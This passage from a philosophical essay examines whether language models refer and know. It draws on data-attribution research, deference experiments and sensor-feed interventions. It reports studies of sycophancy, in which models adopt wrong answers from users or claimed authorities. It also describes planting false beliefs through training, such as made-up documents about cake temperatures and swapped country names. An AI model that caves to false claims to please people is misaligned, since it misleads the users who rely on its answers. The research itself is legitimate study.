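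Nadkarni and colleagues looked more closely at when a model learns a fact. They used OLMo 2, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data, and reran only short stretches of its training. They picked facts that the model first got right at the end of a stretch, then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the score the model would get by always giving the most common answer. To suppress the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned *either* thing, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. Some of the accuracy that remained in the first test may come from earlier stretches of training, which the researchers didn't change.

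### Influence functions

An influence function estimates a document's effect without any retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took this idea from the statistics of the 1970s and applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights. Suppose there are *N* training documents and somebody adds another copy of document *z*. The estimated change in some quantity *f*, such as the log-probability of the answer "Paris", is

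*change in f ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

- **∇L(z)** lists how much the loss on document *z* would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- **H**, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss on all the documents curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, **H⁻¹**, shrinks changes that would quickly make the model worse at predicting the rest of its training text.
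- **∇f** lists how much *f* would rise if each weight increased slightly.
- **1/N** is there because *z* is one document among *N*.

So the formula estimates how far document *z* pushes the weights in directions that make "Paris" more likely. It works very well in simple cases. For example, a "model" could be just the average of 100 measurements, with half the squared error as its loss. If the average is 10 and a measurement of 20 is added, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1, and the true rise is 0.099.

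The formula assumes that training has found a single best set of weights, but developers usually stop training a language model before that point, and many sets of weights may do about equally well. Grosse and colleagues explain that in practice the method instead estimates how the weights would shift if we improved the model's prediction of *z* while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to what they are now. They expect it to miss cases where training reorganises a model more thoroughly. The Hessian is also far too large to compute exactly, so researchers have to approximate it.

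On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no document scored above 1 on any of the eight questions they plotted, so the answers seem to have come from many documents together. A document had a significant influence only if words related to the question came before words related to the answer, which fits the one-way edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

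The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because the method requires ∇L(z) for every document considered. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, say that ranking all the training text for one question would take about as much computation as training the model. They therefore sampled 5 million documents and ranked those for two models from Cohere. They found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were harder.

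For arithmetic and algebra, the answers appeared in the top 500 documents for only 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger one's. The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation, for example with a few lines of code that compute the slope of a line. This is no objection to Goldman's causal theory of knowledge, which never covered mathematics. But a model might also work out an empirical fact that no document ever stated, such as the temperature at which water boils on a particular mountain.

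Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work backwards from a model's answer. They adjust the model to make that answer more likely, then less likely, and see which training documents it now predicts better or worse. They still call finding the most influential data a fundamental open problem.

### Pages that state a fact

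*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. Often, these examples do not state the fact.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million web passages in its training text. Their method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each passage, corrects it in roughly the way an influence function does, and compresses it to 65,536 numbers. It then scores each passage by how similar its numbers are to those for a question and its answer. The stored numbers take up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse them for every later question.

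Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight. Gecko is a neural network that ranks passages by similarity in meaning. For each of about 5,400 facts, the researchers checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

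| Method | Facts with a passage in the top ten that states them | Average change in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding pages that state the fact, but the pages that TrackStar found had more influence on the model. Some of them mention only the answer, and others only match the form of the sentence. For the model's answer that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, TrackStar's top passage is about Gerlaw City, which "is named after Robert Gerlaw". The gap between the pages that state a fact and the pages that influence the model narrowed as models got larger and trained for longer, so it may be smaller in current models.

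The last column of the table, however, measures what a finished model would gain from training on a passage again, so it doesn't quite show what the model originally learned from. If the model learned a fact from a page early in training, it may have little left to learn from that page, which would then get a low score. Chang and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with the most common facts.

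Retraining avoids this objection, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined it with influence functions. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text with sentences about the facts that the first model had learned removed. They deleted every sentence that mentioned both things in such a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one of them if it was fairly uncommon. The second model's accuracy on 3,221 facts was only 3.2 points below the first model's 20.5%.

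The drop was small because the second model gained some facts as well as losing others. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the second lost 261 of those. One gain was the capital of the Czech Republic. "Warsaw" had been removed from many sentences, so the second model was less likely to choose it over "Prague". About 400 of the original facts survived the deletion, so the model must have had other ways of getting them right.

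Sindlinger and colleagues then computed influence scores for the lost facts, where the deleted sentences had made a difference. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both things in the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Some of the sentences that mentioned just one were presumably among those deleted, so ranking them highly wasn't necessarily a mistake. The models were also very small, and the researchers trained each version only once.

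Tracing works better when few documents could be responsible. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false statements in training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. When they removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each person or thing and retrained the model, it gave the false answers less often.

These results are a problem for the simple causal argument that a model knows a fact because its training text contained a page stating it and the model now answers correctly. The page may have played little part in the answer. If so, it resembles the original lava in Goldman's example, which played no part in the man's belief.

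### Searching for the exact words

A much faster method searches the training text for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, searching 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so it can look up a phrase almost at once. The system finds stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer, and users can often open the web page that a document came from.

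Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A match shows that the words were in the training text, but the model might have given the same answer without them. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, and Ruis and colleagues often found answers in influential documents in Spanish or Portuguese. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace also did badly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because every new name interrupts the match.

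### A poet and a runner

Chang and colleagues asked their model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, a minor Dutch poet. The model's output, "Dutch", was correct. The passage TrackStar ranked highest covers his birth in Amsterdam in 1877, his parents, his marriage, and his death in Bergen in 1924, but doesn't mention what language he spoke.

The passage doesn't name its author either. It looks like an entry on a genealogy website, and stock phrases such as "of unspecified causes" suggest that a program filled in a template from somebody's family tree. Whoever compiled the tree probably never met the poet. The likely chain is something like this:

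1. Somebody, probably his father, reported the birth to a registrar in Amsterdam, who wrote it down.
2. A genealogist copied the details from the register, or from someone else who had.
3. The website published them, and a crawler copied the page into the collection that Chang and colleagues used.
4. Training on the page changed the model's weights slightly.
5. Partly because of that change, the model answered "Dutch".

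Tracing provides evidence for the last two steps, and the training text shows that a crawler copied the page. The first two steps are guesses. To check them, somebody would have to find the website, ask where its data came from, and compare the entry with the Amsterdam register, none of which involves the model.

It is also unclear how the model got from the page to the answer. It may have combined "born in Amsterdam" with information about the city from other pages, or relied on the poet's surname. One could test this by changing his birthplace to London throughout the training text and training the model again. If it still answered "Dutch", the surname was probably enough.

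The model also correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye, an Ethiopian marathon runner, died in Addis Ababa. But neither of the top two passages mentions him. The first is about Alemayehu G. Mariam, a politics professor in California who writes about Ethiopia, and the second is a comment praising a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model doesn't know about the person and guesses from the name. A report of the runner's death might have taught the model the answer earlier in training, but if the model guessed, it was right only by luck.

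### Knowledge more than reference

The name in each question refers to the right man, whichever pages the answer depends on. The researchers took the names from a database with an entry for each person, and the model continued the researchers' use of those names. So tracing hardly affects what we should say about reference in these two cases. But it greatly affects whether we should say the model knew the answers, because it suggests that one answer came from a page about the man in question and the other from pages about two other people.

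A false page can pass on a name as well as a true one, as the conspiracy theorist's claim about Obama did for Martha. So if a model can inherit reference at all, it can inherit it from almost any page about the person. Whether the model has knowledge depends on whether the page was true, how its author knew, and whether the model relied on it. Tracing an answer to its training data therefore bears more on whether the model knows something than on whether its words refer.

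The exceptions are names with several bearers or none, where finding the source can decide what the name refers to. If a chatbot credits a non-existent book to someone who shares a real person's name, searching the training text could help settle where the name came from. Tracing "Lillian Virginia Mountweazel" would lead to the encyclopedia entry, and anyone who asked its editors would learn that she never existed.

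A low influence score proves little even about knowledge, because Goldman's causal theory doesn't require any one page to be indispensable. A model may also know a fact that the influential pages don't state. Inferring the poet's language from his birthplace would be reliable, because people born in Amsterdam to Dutch parents nearly always grow up speaking Dutch, but guessing where people died from their first names is not reliable.

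Tracing can also help researchers decide whether a test of reliability should count recalling capitals and inventing delivery days as one mechanism or two. They could sort a model's answers by the kind of page they depend on, then count how often the answers in each group are right. If answers that depend on pages about the right person are usually true and those that depend on pages about namesakes are often false, it makes sense to treat the two groups as coming from different mechanisms.

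Tracing can't distinguish the twin models. Every term in the influence formula comes from the weights and the text, which are the same on both planets, so each document gets the same score on Earth and on Twin Earth. An exact-text search would also return the same pages. But a trace does lead to a document, and the staff on Earth can then find out which liquid the document's author drank and called "water".

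### Closed collections and text written by models

All these methods require access to the training text, which companies often keep secret. Several members of Ruis's team worked at Cohere, so they had this access for its models. Outsiders can search the public web for the same facts, but a matching page shows only where a model *could* have learned them.

Tracing is also harder when another model wrote some of the training text. Suppose one model guesses that the runner died in Addis Ababa, and somebody publishes the guess on a web page. A second model trains on the page and gives the same answer. Tracing that answer would lead to a page that states it directly, which looks like much better evidence than a song title, even though nobody involved in writing the page had any information about his death. To find this out, researchers would have to recognize that a model wrote the page and then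 trace the first model's answer, which they can't do if its training text is secret or lost.

The runner's name could survive this process, since a machine can pass on a name without knowing anything about the person it refers to. Knowledge is lost more easily, because several pages that agree are good evidence only if their authors had separate sources. A hundred pages that repeat one model's guess are no better evidence than the guess itself.

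The retraining experiment is also harder to define when a model's own output ends up in its later training text. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems that affect their own future data in this way. Leaving out one early document would change what such a system writes, and so what it later learns from. Removing only that document from the training data would leave in later pages that might never have existed without it.

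A page's date can help show whether its content came from a person. The genealogy page about Adama van Scheltema comes from a web collection made in 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT, so its author was probably a person or a simple program working from a person's records. It is much harder to be sure about a page from 2026.

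## Behavioural tests and experiments that change the world

Most people who want to know what a model's words refer to can't search its training text. They can only test its answers, usually with a benchmark, which is a list of questions with an answer key. No benchmark can tell the twin models apart, because they give the same answer to every question.

Asking a chatbot about reference directly is a poor test of what its own words refer to. If you tell a current chatbot the Twin Earth story, it will say that Oscar₂'s "water" refers to XYZ, and it will probably say that its own word refers to H₂O. But its training text includes fifty years of commentary on Putnam, so the first answer shows that the model has absorbed a famous piece of philosophy, and the second repeats what people on Earth write about water. In 1750, Oscar₁ could not have said that his word referred to H₂O, since he had never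 heard of H₂O, yet on Putnam's view it did. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) extends the Twin Earth story to thinkers who have language but no senses, and suggests that it could apply to language models too, if they refer at all.

Behaviour can tell us more if we design a test around one particular relation, such as deference.

### Correcting a model

To test for deference, pick a technical term that a model only half-understands, perhaps the name of a rare disease, and wait until the model misapplies it. Then correct it, varying whether the correction is right and who makes it. A speaker who defers to specialists should respond roughly like this:

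| Who makes the correction | The correction is right | The correction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist | Accepts it | Accepts it, but drops it when other specialists disagree |
| A passer-by | Accepts it after checking | Keeps to the specialists' usage |

A model that agrees with everybody, which is an extreme form of what researchers call sycophancy, would accept all four corrections, so a model's acceptance of a right correction is very weak evidence of deference. The test is only a proposal. In the closest published experiments, researchers correct a model's answers to factual questions or give a word a new meaning, but they don't correct a model's misuse of a term.

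Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used multiple-choice questions that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly. They added a sentence supporting a wrong option and varied the source it was attributed to. The models switched to the wrong option more often when the source was an expert or textbook than when it was the user, and more often for the user than for an unnamed friend. When a professor and the user supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's.

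The researchers also tested whether the models were just trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, so the models weren't agreeing just because the user would see the answer.

The models differed widely in how often they adopted suggestions. In a version where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from more credible sources. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Deference predicts a gap between sources, and Sonnet's was larger, but Sonnet also adopted most suggestions from either source. A deference test should therefore report both the gap and the overall adoption rate.

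The specialist in a deference test should also be someone other than the user, because models tend to defer less to a user's claimed expertise than to an outside source. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found much larger effects from outside sources. A note that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer reversed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. A user's claim to be an expert had less effect in most of the models.

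If deferring to sources and agreeing with users were the same process inside a model, it would be hard to rule out sycophancy as the explanation for any result. The evidence is mixed, but the two processes seem to overlap without being identical. Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users in each of two small models. Both models then also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Kumar and Chopra instead removed directions from a model's activations. In Qwen3.5, removing the direction for sources cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points but agreement with wrong users by only 16.8. Removing the direction for users cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6.

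*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models' stated preferences differ considerably from the preferences shown in their behaviour, so asking a model whom it trusts is not enough to determine whose information it relies on.

### When the definition is somewhere else

Correcting an answer is different from correcting the use of a word. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave models 1,244 items that stated a new meaning for a familiar word. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the new definition, the two GPT models went back to the usual meaning on about 98% of items. This fits Koch's view that words in a model's output keep their ordinary reference by default. Following a new definition isn't yet deference, since someone can play along with a definition without accepting it as a correction.

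The new meaning can also be fragile. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". Across 870 such pairs, the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59% in sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". But after a single ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs, "mouse" was again more probable than "letter". A speaker who accepted somebody's authority over the word's meaning would not give up the new meaning so easily.

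Contracts provide a more natural test because they fix what their words mean. One of Wu and Xiao's contracts uses "Trademarks" only for the names in an attached list, and another clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Asked about a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly when it saw the clause alone and correctly when it also saw the definition. On questions with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 70% of the time without the definition and 97% with it. Having it explain the term itself first raised its accuracy only to 71%.

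The model also gave little sign that it lacked information. Of its 229 wrong answers, it repeated 93 in all ten further attempts. A careful reader would want to see the definition before answering, but these questions were multiple-choice, so they didn't test whether the model would have requested it. A deference test should allow the model to request the definition.

### Deference during training

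Deference might happen during training rather than in conversation. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that a model already defers appropriately when training adjusts its use of words to human usage. If so, how it responds to corrections matters much less. Tuning complicates this, because it may teach a model to give in to users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers find sycophancy before tuning, while others conclude that untuned models "barely cave".

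In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn during training whose definitions to follow. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so a definition might be that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags, each standing for a different source. In the first stage, the model was also trained on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with the first source's definitions and never with the second's.

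In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases without any questions. Its later answers fitted the definitions from the reliable source better, although both sources' definitions were now correct. The effect was small. Puzzlingly, when the researchers asked directly whom an alias named, the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable one. Still, this experiment is closer to Burge's case than the experiments with professors and textbooks, because it concerns what a name stands for and the model had to learn from experience which source was reliable.

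Even a perfect result wouldn't by itself show what a model's word refers to. If a model defers to chemists about "water", its word refers to H₂O only if theirs does, and we would have to study the chemists to find out whether it does.

### Moving a name to a new bearer

The name "Madagascar" came to refer to an island instead of part of the mainland because people changed how they used it. Researchers could try to produce a similar shift with a language model. They would choose two real villages, one with a salt mine and one with a lighthouse, and train a small model on text that identifies both by map reference and uses the name "Varn" only for the mining village. They would then continue training on text by people who use "Varn" for the other village, leaving out every mention of its lighthouse. Finally, they would ask the model what sailors see as they approach Varn.

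If the model says "a lighthouse", it can't have copied the answer from a sentence about Varn, so the name must now give it access to what it had learned about the second village. This experiment is also only a proposal, and it needs a control because further training makes models forget things. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) studied this forgetting by training models on new concepts and then on a different dataset. A second model trained on unrelated text for the same length of time would show how much of what it had learned about the salt mine is forgotten anyway.

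The nearest published experiment changed a word that doesn't refer to anything. The reasoning examples used to train Olmo-3-7B often begin with "Okay", and making the model start its answers that way helps it solve mathematics problems. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of the training text. Accuracy when answers started with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. But the model still used "chicken" for the bird and the food, and "Okay" still worked, probably because the model had learned it earlier. A model might similarly keep both villages under the name "Varn" and choose between them by context, as people do with the two Aristotles.

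The lighthouse answer could also be a mistake about the mining village. The model may still be referring to that village but have picked up false information about it, like Kripke's speaker with "Gödel". Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced many such changes in *Believe It or Not*. After they trained a model on made-up documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F, it recommended that temperature, but nobody would conclude that "cake" had come to refer to something else.

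Which of these has happened depends on the people who wrote the new text. If they were confused about where Varn is, the model has picked up their confusion, but if they now use "Varn" as the name of the lighthouse village, the model's use of the name probably refers to that village too. The model's answers could be the same in both cases, but the experimenters know which case holds because they arranged it.

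### Testing for knowledge

For four of their five definitions of knowledge, Fierro and colleagues suggest how to test a model. They don't recommend using the one that treats knowledge as basic. Applied to the claim that water boils at 100°C at sea level, their suggestions are roughly these:

- **True belief.** Check that the model is confident of the claim and of a sample of things that follow from it, such as that an open pan of water won't reach 130°C. It should have little confidence in anything that implies the opposite.
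- **Justified true belief.** Check its confidence, then either trace the belief to training text that plainly states it or ask for the reasoning and verify each step.
- **Virtue.** Trace the belief to training text and show that the model treats this text as reliable, perhaps with a probe.
- **Prediction.** Test only the consequences that matter for some task, such as cooking, and allow occasional mistakes.

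Rewording the question is an easy first check, because a model that guessed at random among four options would get ten rewordings right only about once in a million attempts. But consistent answers can come from a bad method. The model that placed the Ethiopian runner's death in Addis Ababa, apparently because of his first name, would probably give the same answer however the question was phrased.

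Questions about neighbouring facts are harder to pass by guessing, since a model that guessed where the runner died may know nothing about his races. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses neighbouring facts to test a model's truthfulness, and also shows models misleading text attributed to a biography in the journal *Nature*. If a model accepts such text, that doesn't prove it lacked the knowledge beforehand. A person who knows a museum's opening hours might also change their mind after reading an official-looking notice.

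Slocum and colleagues ran more demanding tests on 24 false claims. For each claim, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 made-up documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The models used many of these claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and kept asserting them when a second model pointed out contradictions. The training worked less well for claims that conflicted with basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

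These tests are good evidence of something like belief, but they can't establish knowledge, because here the beliefs were false. True beliefs wouldn't be enough either. If one of the invented claims happened to come true next year, the model would pass every consistency test and be right about the world, but only by coincidence, since a text generator made up the claim.

### Heating the water

When a model receives input from search, a camera, a sensor or a robot, an experimenter can change the thing itself and leave the question alone. Suppose there is a thermometer in a beaker of water. Software keeps writing its reading into the model's prompt, and a user asks how hot the water is. The experimenter heats the water and calculates

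*effect = average answer with the water set to 80°C − average answer with it set to 20°C*

If everything works, the effect is 60 degrees. If the experimenter holds the feed at 20 and heats the water again, the effect should be zero, which would confirm that the feed carries the information. Just watching the temperature change would be weaker evidence because a model could, for example, give fairly accurate answers about an outdoor thermometer from the date and the name of the town.

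The experimenter can also interfere further along the chain. The table shows what to expect from a model that simply repeats its feed. All temperatures are in °C.

| What the experimenter does | Water | Thermometer | Text in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Heats the water | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Makes the thermometer read too high | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
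| Makes the software print the wrong number | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Heating the water shows a live causal link from the temperature to the answer, which no training text could provide. But the results don't show what the model's state is about. If it is about the temperature, the model is mistaken when the thermometer reads too high. If it is about the thermometer's reading, the model is right in that case and mistaken only when the software prints the wrong number. If it is about the text, the model is never mistaken. All three interpretations predict the same answers. The fact that the answer always matches the text doesn't show that the state is about the text, because a person who trusts a faulty thermometer also repeats its reading, and we would say they have a false belief about the water.

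A second source of information, such as a camera, would help. Suppose the camera shows ice floating in the beaker while the thermometer feed reads 30. If the model concludes that the thermometer must be wrong, it is treating the number as evidence about something else, most plausibly the water's temperature. If it repeats the feed regardless, we have no reason to think its answer is about the temperature rather than the text.

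Current models may put too much trust in such a feed. When Shapira and colleagues had a lookup tool return a wrong answer, models were especially likely to adopt it. Most were nearly as likely to adopt it when the user just said that the tool had returned it. So typing "the thermometer says 30" might affect a model's answer almost as much as changing the feed. The researchers changed what the tool returned, not anything in the world that it was reporting on.

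Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, separates what a model's states are about from whether anything can correct its latest answer. A laboratory instrument and a text-only model might both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It means the same in both cases, but only the instrument's result would change if the sample did. Besides this live link, correction requires a check that detects the error without sharing it, a diagnosis of what went wrong, and a resulting change in the answer. Comparing two thermometers from the same faulty batch won't reveal the fault, because their readings will agree, and a monitor that does detect it won't lead to a correction if everybody ignores its alerts.

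A camera shows immediately that somebody has moved a cup, but a search tool shows a museum's new closing time only after someone updates a web page. If the model controls a robot, an experimenter could secretly move an object after the robot has put it down and see whether the model revises its plan. But a live connection doesn't guarantee that the model's states are about the cup or the museum, for the same reasons that training on images doesn't.

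The thermometer also gives the model no information about which liquid is in the beaker. If the experimenter replaced the water with glycerine or XYZ at the same temperature, the model would still output that the water is at 80°C. But Oscar₁ couldn't have detected the switch to XYZ either, so the model's failure to detect it doesn't show that its word "water" doesn't refer to H₂O.

The live link does make a clear difference to knowledge. If the model that promised a package on Tuesday had had a working tracking feed, a delay would have changed its answer. One correct answer wouldn't show whether the feed was working, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the water is at 20. To test the feed, somebody has to delay a package and check whether the model's answer changes.

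## Whether the causal link must be verified before knowledge is attributed

In 1750 one of Oscar's neighbours might have said that Oscar knew that water puts out fires. On Putnam's view this was true only if Oscar's thought was about H₂O, because the neighbour's word "water" referred to H₂O. The neighbour had never heard of H₂O but still had good reason to say it. What makes an attribution true can therefore differ from what justifies someone in making it. In the same way, a diagnosis of measles can be wrong even when a doctor has excellent grounds for it, or right when it is only a passer-by's guess.

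Content externalism concerns what makes attributions true, while the causal-relation problem concerns what justifies them. Someone might have evidence for the causal relation beyond the model's weights and answers, or might be entitled to assume the relation holds until something suggests otherwise.

### The same standard for people and models

People routinely attribute knowledge to one another without tracing where their words came from. A teacher who hears a pupil say that Vienna is the capital of Austria doesn't ask how the name "Vienna" reached the pupil. If the teacher is right not to ask, it seems unfair to insist on tracing the name before attributing knowledge to a model that gives the same answer.

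Whether the comparison works depends on why the teacher is right not to ask. Part of the reason is that the pupil learned to talk much as the teacher did, from people in the same surroundings. More generally, philosophers disagree about whether thinking of Vienna takes an intention, a history of selection or membership of a community, but an ordinary pupil has all three. Most philosophers would give up a theory that implied pupils can't think about Vienna. So the teacher can be confident that the pupil stands in the right relation to Vienna without knowing which relation that is. Nobody can have this confidence about a model, because a model may meet the conditions of one theory and fail those of another.

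The fact that people naturally attribute knowledge to chatbots does not support those attributions either. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better models become at mimicking human language, the more easily people see them as more human than they are, and that words like "knows" and "believes" make this worse. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, describes attributing mental states from behaviour as an evolved ability that people need to cooperate, and cites research in which people saw more agency in a model after as few as three exposures to its output. If fluent talk triggers this ability no matter what produces the talk, our inclination to say that a chatbot knows something is poor evidence that it does.

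Since nobody traces "Vienna" separately for every pupil, a sceptic can't reasonably ask for every word to be traced separately for every model. It would be enough to show once that training on human text gives models the right kind of relation to what the text is about. People could then assume that the relation holds in particular cases, as they assume that a thermometer works because the manufacturer has tested others like it.

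Even then, the assumption would be safer for content than for knowledge. A person who can say where an obscure marathon runner died has probably read or heard it somewhere. A model may have guessed it from the runner's first name. So a correct answer to an obscure question is weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a person, even if both refer to the same runner.

### Living on the same planet

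Another reply is that the twin models are too far-fetched to matter. Anyone who says that a model knows something about water lives on the same planet as the people who wrote its training text. If the model inherits the content of that text, its states are about the liquid that the speaker also calls "water". The speaker doesn't need to know what the liquid is made of, only that it is the same liquid, which nobody seriously doubts.

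A common view of knowledge supports attributing knowledge without first verifying the causal link. Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, notes that someone can know by looking that they are holding a dime, even if they haven't checked the neighbourhood for counterfeits. They need to rule out only the relevant alternatives, and an alternative isn't relevant just because it is possible. Twin Earth is possible, but it isn't a relevant alternative for language models because none of their training text comes from there.

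According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory McCulloch objected that externalists can't use a fictional planet to support their view and then dismiss other fictions as irrelevant. But the Twin Earth story is supposed to show what content depends on, and for that it only has to be possible. Whether someone knows that they are holding a dime depends instead on what could easily have happened, so remote possibilities don't matter.

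But an alternative can become relevant without anyone noticing. Boghossian adds that if there is a lot of counterfeit money about, the person doesn't know that the coin is a dime, even if they have never heard of the counterfeits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a real case involving words. British and American English swap the meanings of "chicory" and "endive", two salad greens that many people can't tell apart. Suppose a model trained on plenty of both writes that chicory has pale, tightly packed leaves. This is true in British English and false in American English, and knowing that all the training text came from Earth doesn't help. The rest of the conversation often shows which green is meant, but not always. Peter Ludlow has argued that such differences between groups of speakers are common. For example, philosophers in different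 circles use "pragmatism" for different but similar doctrines.

Shared surroundings answer the worry about H₂O and XYZ well, but they work less well for words whose meaning changes from place to place. They don't answer someone who doesn't question that the training text came from Earth but doubts that a model has the right *kind* of relation to anything. The ants whose trail spelled "Peano" were on Earth too, and the swamp model, whose weights match a trained model's by coincidence, could appear in an office in London. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) raises this doubt by claiming that models learn patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself, and that people then assign meanings to what the models produce. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise it by pointing to the intention that Kripke required of anyone who borrows a name.

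Answering them takes an argument about what reference and content require. Koch argues that training can replace Kripke's intention, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference tuning can give a model's states the function of tracking facts. Someone who accepts either argument can then use shared surroundings to say which liquid the model's states are about.

### A log of what a model thinks

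In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew only the physical facts about him. Chalmers sets a similar task for AI, which is to work out a system's beliefs and goals from computational facts such as its weights, activations and history. His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of these attitudes. A log for a chess program might record that it aims to win, and that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8.

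If externalism is right, a model's weights and activations aren't enough to determine what every entry in its log should be. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this.

The first option is to also give the interpreter facts about the system's environment. Chalmers sees two difficulties: it isn't obvious in advance which facts to include, and some of them may be unknown. The second difficulty is less serious than it sounds. Someone on Earth in 1750 who kept a log for the Earth model could have correctly written "believes that water puts out fires", because their own word "water" already referred to the right liquid.

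The second option is to log only narrow content, which internal duplicates share. The third is to use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions where they aren't. For example, the interpreter might log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Chalmers thinks this usually loses little explanatory power.

Describing water as "the clear liquid around here" loses some accuracy. Vodka is also a clear liquid around here, and the water in a muddy river isn't clear. A longer description could handle these cases, but "here" is harder to fix. If the model runs on a server in the desert, the clear liquid around the server may be mostly coolant. "Here" has to mean the place where the writers of the training text lived, so the description still needs a fact about the environment to pick out any liquid.

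Replacing a name with a description can also hide a mistake. Suppose that a model, like Luke, has learned only one thing about Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. If the interpreter keeps the name, the belief recorded in the log is that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which is false. If the interpreter replaces the name with the description that the model associates with it, the recorded belief is that the person who proved arithmetic incomplete proved arithmetic incomplete, which is trivially true. The interpreter could keep the error by writing "the person called 'Peano' in the training text" instead, but someone would have to know the history of the name to find out who that person is, and so that the belief is false.

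### The same state in a test and in use

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent by emailing it a request to close Dana Whitlock's bank account. The developer has made up both the customer and the bank. Later a real bank uses the agent, which receives exactly the same text, but this time Dana Whitlock is a real customer. With the same input and the same random choices, the agent's activations will be the same as in the test.

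In wide terms, the two logs should differ, because the entry "Goal: close Dana Whitlock's account" is about a particular woman in the real bank, but no such person exists in the test. In narrow terms, the goal in both logs could be to close the account of the customer named in the email.

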